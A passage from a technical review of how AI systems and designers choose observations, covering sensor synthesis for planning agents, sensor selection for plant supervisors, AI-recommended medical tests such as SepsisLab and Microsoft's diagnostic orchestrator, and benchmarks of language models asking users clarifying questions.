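Konsta and colleagues gave these equations to Z3, a general-purpose solver, which took about 20 seconds on a 24-by-24 grid with fixed moves. A less demanding threshold often made the solver slower. On a line of seven cells, it took 0.08 seconds when the threshold was the best possible average, 2 steps, and 15 seconds when the threshold was 4.5. It ran out of time at 5.5 but was fast again at 5.75.

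Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*, first rewrote the equations so that the solver could treat *y* as true or false instead of as a number. They then found a way to avoid most of the search. Their algorithm starts by grouping states that have the same set of best moves. The three-by-three grid has three such groups. Right and down are equally good in the top left block of four cells, only down is best in the two cells above the goal, and only right is best in the two cells to the left of the goal. The first group shares a best move with each of the others, so the algorithm can merge it with either, which leaves two observations.

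| Grid problem | 2024 method | Rewritten equations | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 by 24, fixed moves | 19.8 s | 0.08 s | 0.01 s |
| 20 by 20, random moves allowed | 19.2 s | 30.9 s | 0.006 s |
| Largest solved, fixed moves | 576 cells | 1,296 cells | 160,801 cells |
| Largest solved, random moves allowed | 400 cells | 400 cells | 100,489 cells |

The times are for the best possible threshold, and the 2024 times come from a different computer, but that explains little of a thousandfold difference. The largest gains apply only when the designer is free to decide which cells look alike. For sensors that each identify one cell, the rewritten equations increased the size of the largest grid from 225 to 10,000 cells with fixed moves, but only from 36 to 256 with random moves. All of these problems use lines, grids and mazes with very regular structure. A road junction has far more kinds of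 situation, and they may not fall into a few groups.

Grouping states by best action can fail when the budget is too small to match full observation. Zvizdenco and colleagues give an example with four starting states and an inescapable trap. The first state requires action *c* and the last requires *b*. In the two middle states the best action is *a*, but *c* leads to the trap from one of them and *b* leads to it from the other. With only two observations, the designer has to pair each middle state with the outer state whose required action doesn't lead to the trap from that middle state. The algorithm never tries this pairing because it keeps the two middle states together. This is a serious gap for safety because states with the same best action can differ in which other actions are acceptable. The researchers added a fallback that searches all possible observation functions if grouping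 finds nothing.

### Proving that the agent will arrive

Safety engineers usually want to prove more than good average performance. Older work asks for a guarantee that the system reaches its goal or never does anything forbidden.

*Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu, 2017) looks for the fewest additional observations that let an agent reach its goal with probability one. It also limits the agent's memory, because memory and sensors can replace each other. In the paper's smallest example, an agent starts at the left end of a row of three cells and has to grab a treasure at the right end. It loses if it hits a wall or grabs in the wrong cell. With three memory states, it doesn't need to tell the cells apart, because it can count its moves: right, right, grab. With two memory states, it can't count that far, so it needs a different observation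 in the treasure's cell.

The problem is NP-complete if the limits on observations and memory are fixed. Chatterjee and colleagues translate it into a long logical formula that is true only if suitable sensors and a suitable policy exist, and a standard solver searches for both. Like the shields described earlier, the formula specifies which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The designer can also add facts about the hardware, for instance that no available sensor can distinguish two particular states.

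The method was tested on three standard problems. In one, a robot on a grid has to avoid capture forever, and the original version gave it 179 observations. Five were enough for a robot with five memory states. On the smallest grid, four were enough with eight memory states, and three with twelve. The largest version had 10,003 states and took 25 minutes. In another problem, a robot has to find its way through corridors with traps that destroy it, and two observations replaced the original 16.

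### Sensors for a supervisor

Engineers of automated plants have studied a similar question for longer. They model a plant as a *discrete-event system*, which changes state when an event occurs, such as a valve opening or a part arriving. A *supervisor* detects the events that have sensors, and it can block some events but not all. The specification lists the sequences of events that the plant should be able to produce.

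*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) gives the classical theorem, which is that a supervisor can enforce a specification exactly if and only if the specification is *controllable* and *observable*. It is controllable if no event that the supervisor can't block ever breaks it. To define observability, let *P*(*h*) be the history *h* with every event that has no sensor erased. The specification is observable if, whenever

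*P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*′),

no event is allowed after *h* but forbidden after *h*′. This is the idea of a safety-relevant distinction applied to whole histories.

Suppose a worker loads a metal press and sometimes reaches back in. The press should close after "load" but not after "load, reach in". If no sensor registers the worker's hand, the supervisor observes only "load" in both cases, and the specification is not observable. A supervisor that never closed the press would be safe, but it would not produce the required behaviour. A light beam across the opening would detect the hand and make the specification observable.

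The designer then wants the smallest set of events that need sensors. Yoo and Lafortune (2002), in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems*, proved that finding this set is NP-complete. The same is true if the aim is *diagnosability*, meaning that an observer can always recognise a hidden fault within a limited number of later events. Rohloff, Khuller and Kortsarz (2005), in *Approximating the Minimal Sensor Selection for Supervisory Control*, related finding the cheapest set of sensors to a problem of cutting paths through a graph, and concluded that no fast algorithm is likely to guarantee even a good approximation. Greedy selection therefore has no guarantee here like the 63% one it has when sensors are substitutes.

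A designer can settle for a set of sensors that is sufficient and minimal, meaning that none of its sensors is superfluous, though a different set might be cheaper. Jiang, Kumar and Garcia (2003) looked for such sets in *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation*. Extra sensors can't make an observable specification unobservable, so the designer can start with every sensor, remove them one at a time, and put back any whose removal breaks the proof.

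Checking the proof can take a lot of computation. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) describes an *observer* that, like a shield, tracks every state the plant might be in. Building the whole observer in advance can take time exponential in the number of states, but updating the set of possible states after each event takes only polynomial time.

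### What the proof covers

A proof of sufficiency covers every sequence of events that the model allows, including some that might not occur in a million test runs, but it doesn't cover events that the model leaves out. In the simulator without ambulances, the driving agent's original observations are provably sufficient because no situation in that model requires it to pull over. The agent would still fail to pull over if it encountered an ambulance outside the simulator.

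A model can include every event but leave out communication delays, an omission much less obvious than a missing vehicle. *Minimization of Sensor Activation in Discrete-Event Systems with Control Delays* (Hou, Weng and Li, 2023) gives an example in which a supervisor saves power by switching sensors on only when it needs them. A hidden fault occurs between events *b* and *a*, so the supervisor first monitors for *b* and then switches on the sensor for *a*. Detecting both shows that the fault has occurred. This works if messages arrive instantly. But if the report of *b* and the command to switch sensors can each arrive late, *a* may occur before its sensor is on. The supervisor then records only *b*, as it would if the fault had not occurred.

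Minimal sets are especially vulnerable to such omissions, because the designer has removed every observation that is redundant in the model. Suppose a box blocks the move right from the top left cell of the three-by-three grid. The agent with two sensors has no memory, so it pushes against the box forever. If a sensor above the goal breaks, the agent also pushes against the wall forever. An agent with memory could notice that something was wrong, because in the model it always reaches a sensor or the goal within two moves. But it couldn't tell whether the cause was a box or a broken sensor. If it could also observe its position, it would know after one move where it was stuck.

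The designer can add blocked passages, broken sensors and late messages to the model and repeat the search, which may show that more sensors are needed. The kind of guarantee that Chatterjee and colleagues prove ignores probabilities, so an ambulance that appears at one junction in a million counts as much in the proof as one that appears at one junction in ten, as long as the model includes it.

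## What happened when AI systems chose medical tests?

Medicine offers the most developed evidence on how well AI systems choose observations, because doctors choose tests under uncertainty, most tests cost money and take time, and hospitals keep the results. The uncertainty arises because nobody has a model of the human body complete enough to prove that a set of tests is sufficient. Much of the evidence comes from SepsisLab, which recommends laboratory tests for patients who may be developing sepsis, and a Microsoft system that works through difficult diagnoses.

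### Ranking the missing tests for sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure in response to an infection. It can kill within hours, while the standard blood culture takes at least eight hours to give a result. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024), Zhang, Yu and colleagues interviewed six clinicians whose hospital used a sepsis alert from Epic, a maker of medical records software. All six ignored the alert. An emergency physician said relying on it would put the department three to four hours behind its own diagnoses. Another physician wanted help deciding which tests to order and when.

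The researchers built SepsisLab in response. It predicts the probability that a patient will develop sepsis within four hours and recommends up to five missing tests. It ranks them by sampling:

1. For each missing result, estimate an average and a spread, assuming a bell curve.
2. Draw a plausible value for every missing result and run the prediction model. Repeat this many times. The standard deviation of the predictions is the current uncertainty, *U*.
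3. For a candidate test *i*, draw one possible result and hold it fixed. Draw the other missing results many times, as before, and call the new standard deviation *U*ᵢ,ₖ.
4. Repeat step 3 for *K* = 500 possible results and take the average, *U*ᵢ = (1/*K*) Σₖ *U*ᵢ,ₖ.
5. Recommend the tests with the largest expected reduction, *U* − *U*ᵢ.

This rule is myopic and favours tests whose results could change the prediction greatly. Clinicians can also select several tests at once and see their expected joint effect, but they have to think of the combination themselves.

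Zhang and colleagues tested the method on records from a public intensive care database. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher risk than a random patient without it. Their main model scored 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the method selected. With the selected results, three simpler models also came within 0.02 of their scores with all results.

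Yin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SepsisLab*, replaced the sampling with a faster formula. The expected fall in the variance of the prediction from test *i* is approximately

*g*ᵢ²σᵢ² + Σⱼ *g*ᵢ*g*ⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ,

where the sum covers the other missing tests, *g* is how steeply the prediction changes with a result, σ is the uncertainty about that result, and ρ is the correlation between two results. A test therefore scores highly if its result is hard to guess and the prediction depends on it. The table gives the AUC on three sets of hospital records.

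| Records | 8% of missing results, chosen at random | 8%, chosen by the formula | All recorded results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public database | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.837 |
| Amsterdam | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.849 |
| Ohio State University | 0.811 | 0.929 | 0.934 |

These figures have a weakness common in simulated acquisition. When the method asked for a test that doctors had not ordered at that time, Yin and colleagues gave it an estimate based on the patient's other results, which contains no new observation. This matters for lactate, an important sign of severe sepsis, because its value was missing about 90% of the time in all three sets.

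Test results are also more likely to be missing for some patients than for others. In the data used in *Early Detection of Septic Shock Onset Using Interpretable Machine Learners*, 93% of hospital visits that led to septic shock had a lactate result, compared with 59% of other visits. Like other tests on hospital records, the simulation therefore provides the least information about patients whom nobody suspected of being ill.

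### Is a less uncertain prediction safer?

A test can make a prediction more precise without changing the treatment. Suppose doctors start antibiotics when the risk of sepsis reaches 20%. A patient's estimated risk is 10%, and two test results are missing. Test A will move the risk to either 4% or 16%, with equal probability. Test B has a 1 in 100 chance of raising it to 60%, and will otherwise lower it to about 9.5%. The table assumes that the effects of the two tests are additive.

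| Test taken | Standard deviation that remains | Treatment changes per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.8 points | – |
| A | 5.0 points | 0 |
| B | 6.0 points | 10, of whom 6 have sepsis |

SepsisLab would rank test A first because it reduces the spread more. But only test B is useful for the decision, because only that test can take the risk past 20%.

SepsisLab's rule for when to recommend tests makes this worse. It recommends them only when the entropy of its prediction is above 0.25, which with natural logarithms means a predicted risk between about 7% and 93%. If test A lowers the predicted risk to 4%, the system stops recommending tests, and the patient never gets test B. Entropy can also stay high when no test would help. If the predicted risk is still 50% after every test has been done, entropy is at its maximum.

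Reducing uncertainty doesn't guarantee a similar gain in accuracy. A news report, *human centred ai tool for sepsis management*, reports that adding 8% more data cut SepsisLab's uncertainty by 70% but raised its accuracy by only 11%. To make the ranking reflect safety, a designer could replace *U* with the expected harm from the treatment decision, as in the harm-weighted objectives described earlier.

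The same six clinicians later tried a prototype for about half an hour each, using the records of ten past patients. All six liked the recommendations, and some felt less in competition with the system than they had with the old alert. One physician responded to a recommendation for lab tests with "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". This response is encouraging for cooperation, but doctors may well order whatever the model recommends, so tests should be ranked by their benefit to the patient. Another physician warned about showing too much information at once.

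None of this work involved treating a patient. Yin and colleagues describe an early deployment at Ohio State's medical centre, where they were recruiting clinicians for an evaluation, but they report no patient outcomes.

### Turning published cases into a test of test selection

SepsisLab ranks a fixed list of tests for one condition. In most diagnoses, the doctor has to think of both the possible diseases and the tests. Nori, Daswani and colleagues built a benchmark for this at Microsoft, using 304 consecutive case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). Each case begins with a summary of two or three sentences. A doctor or an AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

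A language model called the *gatekeeper* holds the full case report and reveals a finding only if the player asks for it specifically. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work" and does not interpret results. Players often request tests that the report doesn't mention. At first the gatekeeper answered that these were not available, but this revealed which lines of enquiry the original doctors had not followed. So the researchers had it invent a result consistent with the rest of the case, without telling the player that the result was invented. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

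A second language model, the *judge*, scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores at least 4, meaning the core disease is right and the patient's care would remain largely the same. Like edge cutting, this scoring ignores differences that don't affect treatment. Doctors graded 112 of these diagnoses and disagreed with the judge's grade on five, usually because they considered it too strict.

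Each case costs $300 per visit plus the price of every test. The player may ask several questions in one visit. A language model translates each order into standard billing codes, and the prices come from one large US health system's 2023 list.

### Five roles for one model

The researchers also built a system called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator to play the game. In it, a single language model plays five doctors who debate before each move.

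| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps the three likeliest diagnoses with their probabilities, and updates them after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for contradictory evidence and for tests that could disprove the favourite |
| Dr. Stewardship | Proposes cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little |
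| Dr. Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and that the reasoning is consistent |

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected that an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrator considered poisoning in hospital from the first round and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795. The patient's answer was the most useful observation, but the orchestrator could ask the question only because it had already considered poisoning.

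The table compares the results. The orchestrator's figures are for versions that used o3.

| Who chose the tests | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Orchestrator without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

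The comparison between o3 alone and the budgeted orchestrator is the most informative for choosing observations, because both use the same underlying model. Better selection cut the cost by 69% with no loss of accuracy. The orchestrator also raised the accuracy of other companies' models by an average of 11 percentage points.

Choosing each test after seeing the last result also saved money. On the 56 most recent cases, a version that made one request at a time was as accurate as one that made requests in batches (both 83.9%), but it cost $3,991 per case instead of $5,084. However, the benchmark doesn't penalize delay, and a sick patient may not have time for a long series of single tests.

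### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The comparison with physicians is much weaker. The 21 participants were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and the researchers barred them from using search engines, language models or other online sources. This was reasonable because the original cases are online, but a doctor with such a patient would normally look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. The physicians also attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the AI systems cover all 304. That difference probably doesn't favor the AI systems, because they tended to do better on the recent cases.

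The invented results are a more serious problem for judging test selection. The gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis when it makes up a result, so a test may work better in the game than in a hospital. In a sample transcript published with the study, the orchestrator's leading diagnosis was an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease. After an invented blood result came back normal, the system switched to Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in tissue. It then ordered a biopsy and specified the findings that would prove the new diagnosis. The gatekeeper invented a biopsy result with those findings, along with leg X-rays that also fit the diagnosis. A real biopsy can miss the affected tissue or give an unclear answer, but a policy that never encounters such results gains little by planning for them.

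All the cases were hard enough to publish, and none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. Nori and colleagues therefore could not determine how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person, or whether it would stop testing an ordinary patient at the right time. A tendency to suspect rare diseases helps on this benchmark but could lead to many needless biopsies in a general clinic.

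Finally, the score gives no extra weight to missing a dangerous disease. The judge's scale distinguishes a diagnosis that would probably lead to harmful care from one that is partly right, but the score counts both as wrong. Dr. Hypothesis tracks only the three most likely diagnoses, so the system may not test for a less likely but deadly disease unless Dr. Challenger raises it. The cost figure covers money but not the risk or pain of a procedure.

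This makes it hard to decide how much testing is enough. Moving from the budgeted orchestrator to the combined panels adds $4,787 per case and 5.6 percentage points of accuracy, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That may be good value if the extra diagnoses are of fatal but curable diseases and poor value if the diseases are untreatable, even though average accuracy is the same in both cases.

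### Later comparisons

International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed version of the study. In this version, also a simulation, the orchestrator was again more accurate than generalist physicians and chose tests with a lower estimated cost. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives its accuracy as 83%. Since o3 dates from 2025, current models may well do better.

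Accurate models can still recommend expensive care, though. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a comparison across 200 cases, in which the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. Similarly, o3 alone spent 2.6 times as much as the physicians in the Microsoft study. By contrast, *AI Models Curb Low-Value Care Lapses* (Yesil, 2026) reports that language models usually avoid ordering tests known to be of little value, but occasionally order one that could lead to a chain of unnecessary procedures. Both findings can be true because a model can avoid well-known wasteful tests and still order too many reasonable ones.

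### A randomised trial of leaving tests out

The clearest evidence from real patients is about tests that a hospital can skip. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an early example, in which Cheng and colleagues used past records to train a policy that decides when to order four blood tests for patients with sepsis. The policy received less reward when it ordered a test whose result was similar to the previous one.

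In *SmartAlert*, Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in two hospitals. Their system predicts when a repeat blood count will be stable and alerts the doctor that it may be unnecessary. In a randomised pilot covering 9,270 admissions, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert, 15% fewer than the 1.82 in the control group. They found no adverse effect on the safety outcomes they tracked.

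This is evidence that an AI system can reduce testing without obvious harm, but it can't rule out rare harm. A repeat blood count usually reveals nothing new, but occasionally it is the first sign of internal bleeding. Even if none of the 9,270 admissions had involved an injury from a skipped test, the rule of three would still allow an injury rate of up to about one in 3,000. The actual limit is higher, because only some of the patients were in the group with alerts.

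SmartAlert tested whether doctors can safely do without an observation. Neither SepsisLab nor the Microsoft study measured whether a test that an AI system *adds* prevents harm. Good performance on past cases can't replace a trial that measures this. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports on a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

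Researchers could run a trial of added tests by randomly assigning patients to the system's recommendations or ordinary care, then comparing time to treatment, deaths and complications from testing. The trial would have to be large. If the recommendations reduced deaths among patients with sepsis from 20% to 16%, researchers would need about 1,450 such patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a condition that kills 2% of patients, detecting the same proportional reduction would take about 17,000 patients in each group.

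## What should a language model ask before it answers or acts?

A language model can obtain many observations by asking. In the Microsoft study, one question about hand sanitiser helped the diagnosis more than a brain scan did. But every question takes somebody's time, and people would rather not answer some of them, so the model has to decide which missing facts are worth asking for. These facts may concern the user, such as whether a person who wants to lose weight has had an eating disorder, or the task, such as when a delivery van has to be back at the depot.

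### Facts about the user

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who asks a chatbot whether it is selfish to sometimes want everything to stop. The chatbot replies that it isn't selfish to feel overwhelmed and want a pause. This would comfort a 27-year-old who is joking about stress at work, but a 19-year-old who is thinking about suicide might take it as permission. The chatbot can't tell them apart because both send the same message. A reply that suggests a helpline and asks what is wrong would be acceptable for both. But many personal questions have no reply that suits everyone, because good advice on whether to leave a partner or take out a loan depends on who is asking.

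The researchers built a benchmark called PENGUIN to measure how much it helps to know the user. It contains 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic, in seven areas that include health, money and relationships. Each scenario pairs a question with a profile of ten attributes: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic situation, education, physical health, mental health, history of self-harm and emotional state. Profiles from Reddit may lack up to three of these. A model answers every question twice, once with the profile and once without.

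GPT-4o, given the full profile, then scores both answers from 1 to 5 on sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit to the particular user. The safety score is the average of these three scores. Across six models, it rose from 2.79 for answers written without the profile to 4.00 for answers written with it.

Few users would tolerate ten questions before every answer. Wu and colleagues gave the model one attribute at a time in 1,000 scenarios to find out which attributes matter most.

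| Attribute given | Average safety score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Gender | 3.33 |
| Age | 3.43 |
| Profession | 3.43 |
| Economic situation | 3.50 |
| Physical health | 3.50 |
| Education | 3.53 |
| Marital status | 3.67 |
| History of self-harm | 3.83 |
| Emotional state | 3.90 |
| Mental health | 3.97 |

These averages cover many kinds of question, so an attribute with a low average can still be decisive in a few. Age adds only 0.31 on average, but it matters a great deal when a 14-year-old asks how to meet an online friend.

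In a further test on 50 scenarios, the model received only three attributes. Results with random sets varied widely, and some were no better than with no attributes. Using the three individually best attributes in every scenario worked moderately well. The best set for each scenario, which the researchers found by trying all 120 combinations, always scored highest.

The fixed set probably fell short partly because its attributes overlap. A person's mental health, emotional state and history of self-harm reveal much of the same information, and a designer who ranks attributes one by one will tend to pick several of the same kind. The comparison also makes the best set look better than it is, because the judge's scores vary somewhat from answer to answer and the highest of 120 is partly luck. No real system could match its score anyway, because the researchers had to reveal all the attributes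 to find out which three to ask for.

### Planning the questions in advance

Wu and colleagues then built a system called RAISE, which chooses questions without any further training of the language model. It does the slow part of the work beforehand, in a *tree search* that explores different sequences of attributes:

1. Take a stored user question and start with no attributes. Add them one at a time, choosing at each step by the rule below.
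2. When the set reaches the budget, generate an answer from those attributes alone and score its safety. Use the score to update the record of every choice that led to it.
3. After many rounds, store the best sequence together with the question.
4. When a new user writes, find stored questions with a similar meaning and use their sequences as a guide to what to ask.
5. Before each question, prompt the model to judge whether it already knows enough to answer safely. If it does, it answers. If not, it asks for the next attribute.

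In step 1, the search adds the attribute *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*U* with *a*) + *c* π₀(*a*) √(Σ_b *N*_b) / (1 + *N*ₐ),

where *U* is the set of attributes chosen so far. *Q* is the average safety score that the search has found after adding *a*, π₀ is a small language model's estimate of how important *a* is, and *N* counts how often the search has tried each option. The second term is large for attributes that look promising but that the search has seldom tried, and *c* sets how much this counts. With the small model's estimates, the search needed only about a quarter of the computation. Because it scores whole sets, it can in principle find attributes that help only in combination.

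Step 5 is a form of abstention. The average score across six models was 2.86 when they answered immediately, 3.56 with abstention, and 3.77 with the planned sequences as well. About three quarters of the gain came from getting the model to hold back its answer and ask questions, and the rest came from planning what to ask. Waiting alone did not produce the gain from abstention, since those models also asked an average of 2.5 questions, compared with 2.7 for the full system.

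Planning also helped some models much more than others, adding 0.51 to the score of Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.01 to that of DeepSeek-7B. The stored sequence largely fixes the order of questions in advance, so a user who reports a history of self-harm may get the same next question as one who doesn't. RAISE also treats all questions as equally hard for users to answer, although most people would find it easier to state their age than to discuss self-harm.

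The abstention step's more serious weakness for safety is that the model itself determines whether it has enough information. If it does not account for the possibility that a message about wanting everything to stop came from someone suicidal, it will not detect that any information is missing.

### What the safety ratings measure

The PENGUIN score is only a rough guide to harm. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of three human raters on 350 cases. But GPT-4o also supplied scores during the tree search, so the planned sequences may partly reflect what GPT-4o scores highly instead of what suits the users.

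A third of the score depends on how well the answer fits the user. A model that doesn't know who is asking can hardly tailor its answer, so it loses marks even when a general answer would do no harm. If the profile raised the mark for fit by three points and changed nothing else, the score would rise by one point, which is most of the 1.21-point rise that Wu and colleagues found. The average can also hide a dangerous answer. An answer that got 5 for empathy, 5 for fit and 1 for sensitivity to risk would score 3.67, which is above the average for models with abstention.

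Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured harm more directly in a later study, *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*. They collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advising wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then rated the same answers with and without a profile, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The rating depended on how likely and severe any harm would be and on the safeguards in the answer, with no separate credit for tailoring the answer to the user.

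| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

One question was how to get in shape for a big event. The answer recommended a moderate calorie deficit, with a minimum of 1,200 calories a day. This is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. A benchmark that ignores who the user is would rate the answer as safe for both.

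Users often mention some of their circumstances without being asked, so the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, five facts raised the rating from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the rating from a judge who knew nothing about the user. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention. On average, the professionals' and users' lists shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

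However, each list was fixed for a whole topic, and the models received only one message. A model that asked follow-up questions might learn a decisive fact, such as recent treatment for anorexia, that a list for the average user leaves out. The sizes of these differences are also uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. The direction of the differences is more reliable because it was the same for all three models and both kinds of advice.

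### Facts that change a plan

Deciding what counts as safe advice is partly a matter of judgement, but in many planning tasks a computer can calculate exactly how much a missing fact matters. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used this in *From Questions to Decisions* to build Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 tasks such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and assigning aircraft to gates. The model under test gets a short request and the organisation's records, which are incomplete or out of date. A simulated operator knows the day's hidden facts but reveals them only in reply to specific questions. The operator will answer if asked when vehicle 1 has to be back, but not if asked whether there are any other constraints.

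To score a plan *x* in a problem θ, the benchmark assigns a loss ℓ(*x*; θ). The loss is 1 if the plan is infeasible, meaning that nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the model already knows a set *S* of hidden facts but not the fact *h*. The regret from not knowing *h* is

Δₕ(*S*) = minₓ max{ ℓ(*x*; θ without *h*), ℓ(*x*; θ with *h*) },

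where both versions of θ include the facts in *S*. Every plan has one loss if *h* holds and another if it doesn't. The regret is the larger of the two, for the plan that keeps this figure lowest.

For example, suppose a vehicle may have a deadline to return. The shortest route is 100 km but misses the deadline, while a 120 km route meets it. If the deadline applies, the short route has a loss of 1 and the long route has no loss. If it doesn't apply, the long route has a loss of 0.2 because it is 20% longer than necessary. The long route is therefore safest, and the regret from not knowing whether the deadline applies is 0.2. If no route were feasible in both cases, the regret would be 1.

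Like the worst-case objective, this measure doesn't use probabilities, so a far-fetched possibility counts as much as a likely one. Every infeasible plan also has a loss of 1, so delivering a parcel late counts the same as assigning a patient a nurse who isn't qualified to treat them.

A fact can also be bad news without being worth asking about. In one task, a factory blends sweets for a profit of $2,800. The records contain an outdated price for glucose syrup, at which the profit would be $3,250. The same blend is best at either price, so the regret from not knowing the new one is 0 once the other facts are known. The new price of maltose does change the best blend, and the regret from not knowing it is 0.093.

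### How a fact's worth depends on the others

Ask2Decide includes a task in which the model plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles. The table shows the regret from not knowing three of the hidden facts.

| Hidden fact | Regret when the model knows only the records | Regret when it knows all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last longer than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
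| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

The return time of vehicle 1 matters a lot at first but hardly at all once the model has the other facts, because they already lead to nearly the same plan. It therefore acts like a substitute for them. The limit on ride length acts like a complement, because it changes nothing by itself but rules out plans that would be best under the other facts alone.

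If a model ranked its questions only once, at the start, it would rank the ride limit last and might never ask about it, so it has to reassess its questions after every answer. Even that may not be enough, because two facts can each have zero regret until the model knows the other, as with the two railway sensors.

Tang and colleagues call the return time of vehicle 2 a *twin*. A twin has the same form as a fact that changes the plan and sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same whether or not it holds. The benchmark's 235 hidden facts include 95 twins. They show whether a model asks for what matters or just asks a lot, because a model that doesn't think ahead to its plan should uncover them as often as useful facts.

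### What four models found out

Tang and colleagues tested four models released in 2026. The table shows how much each model had learned by the time it submitted its first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Plan-changing facts uncovered | Twins uncovered | First plans that were infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
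| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models had all the hidden facts from the start, only 5–28% of their plans were infeasible, so most of the failures came from missing information.

The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered useful facts only slightly more often than twins. The difference was 5 to 11 percentage points, which may be partly chance, since there were 43 tasks and each was run once. The difference disappeared in the 17 larger tasks for which the solver could prove the best plan. GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions there, 11.2 per task, but it uncovered 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins, perhaps because a large problem has so many vehicles, flights or clients to ask about. As one remedy, the researchers suggest letting the solver rank candidate questions by regret. The model would first have to guess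 what the hidden facts might be, since the solver can only compare possibilities it is given.

When a plan was infeasible, the operator could reject it and the model could revise it up to twice. This helped every model, including GLM-5.3 Flash, which had asked almost nothing and whose average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62. A test that scores only the final plan would therefore hide how poorly a model asks questions. If nobody checks the plan before the vehicles leave, the first plan is also the one that matters for safety.

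Feedback from people is less helpful than feedback from the usual simulated users. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies said or hinted that it was wrong without giving the fact that would correct it. An ordinary language model in the same role left out that fact in 7% of replies. The researchers therefore adjusted their simulated operator to match the participants, and it then left out the fact in 48% of replies. Most studies of question-asking rely on simulated users, so they may make recovering from a mistake look easier than it is.

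### Putting a price on each question

The models in Ask2Decide had no explicit rule for choosing questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a language model such a rule. Like BED-LLM, it keeps a list of possible answers with probabilities and simulates the reply to each candidate question, but it scores questions by their effect on the decision instead of by information. At each turn, the method works as follows:

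1. The model estimates the probability of each possibility, such as each disease a patient might have.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of replies, such as "yes" and "no".
3. For every question and reply, it estimates how likely the reply is and what the probabilities would then be.
4. The method calculates each question's VoI and subtracts the cost of asking.
5. It asks the question with the highest net value. If none is above zero, it takes the best action on current beliefs.

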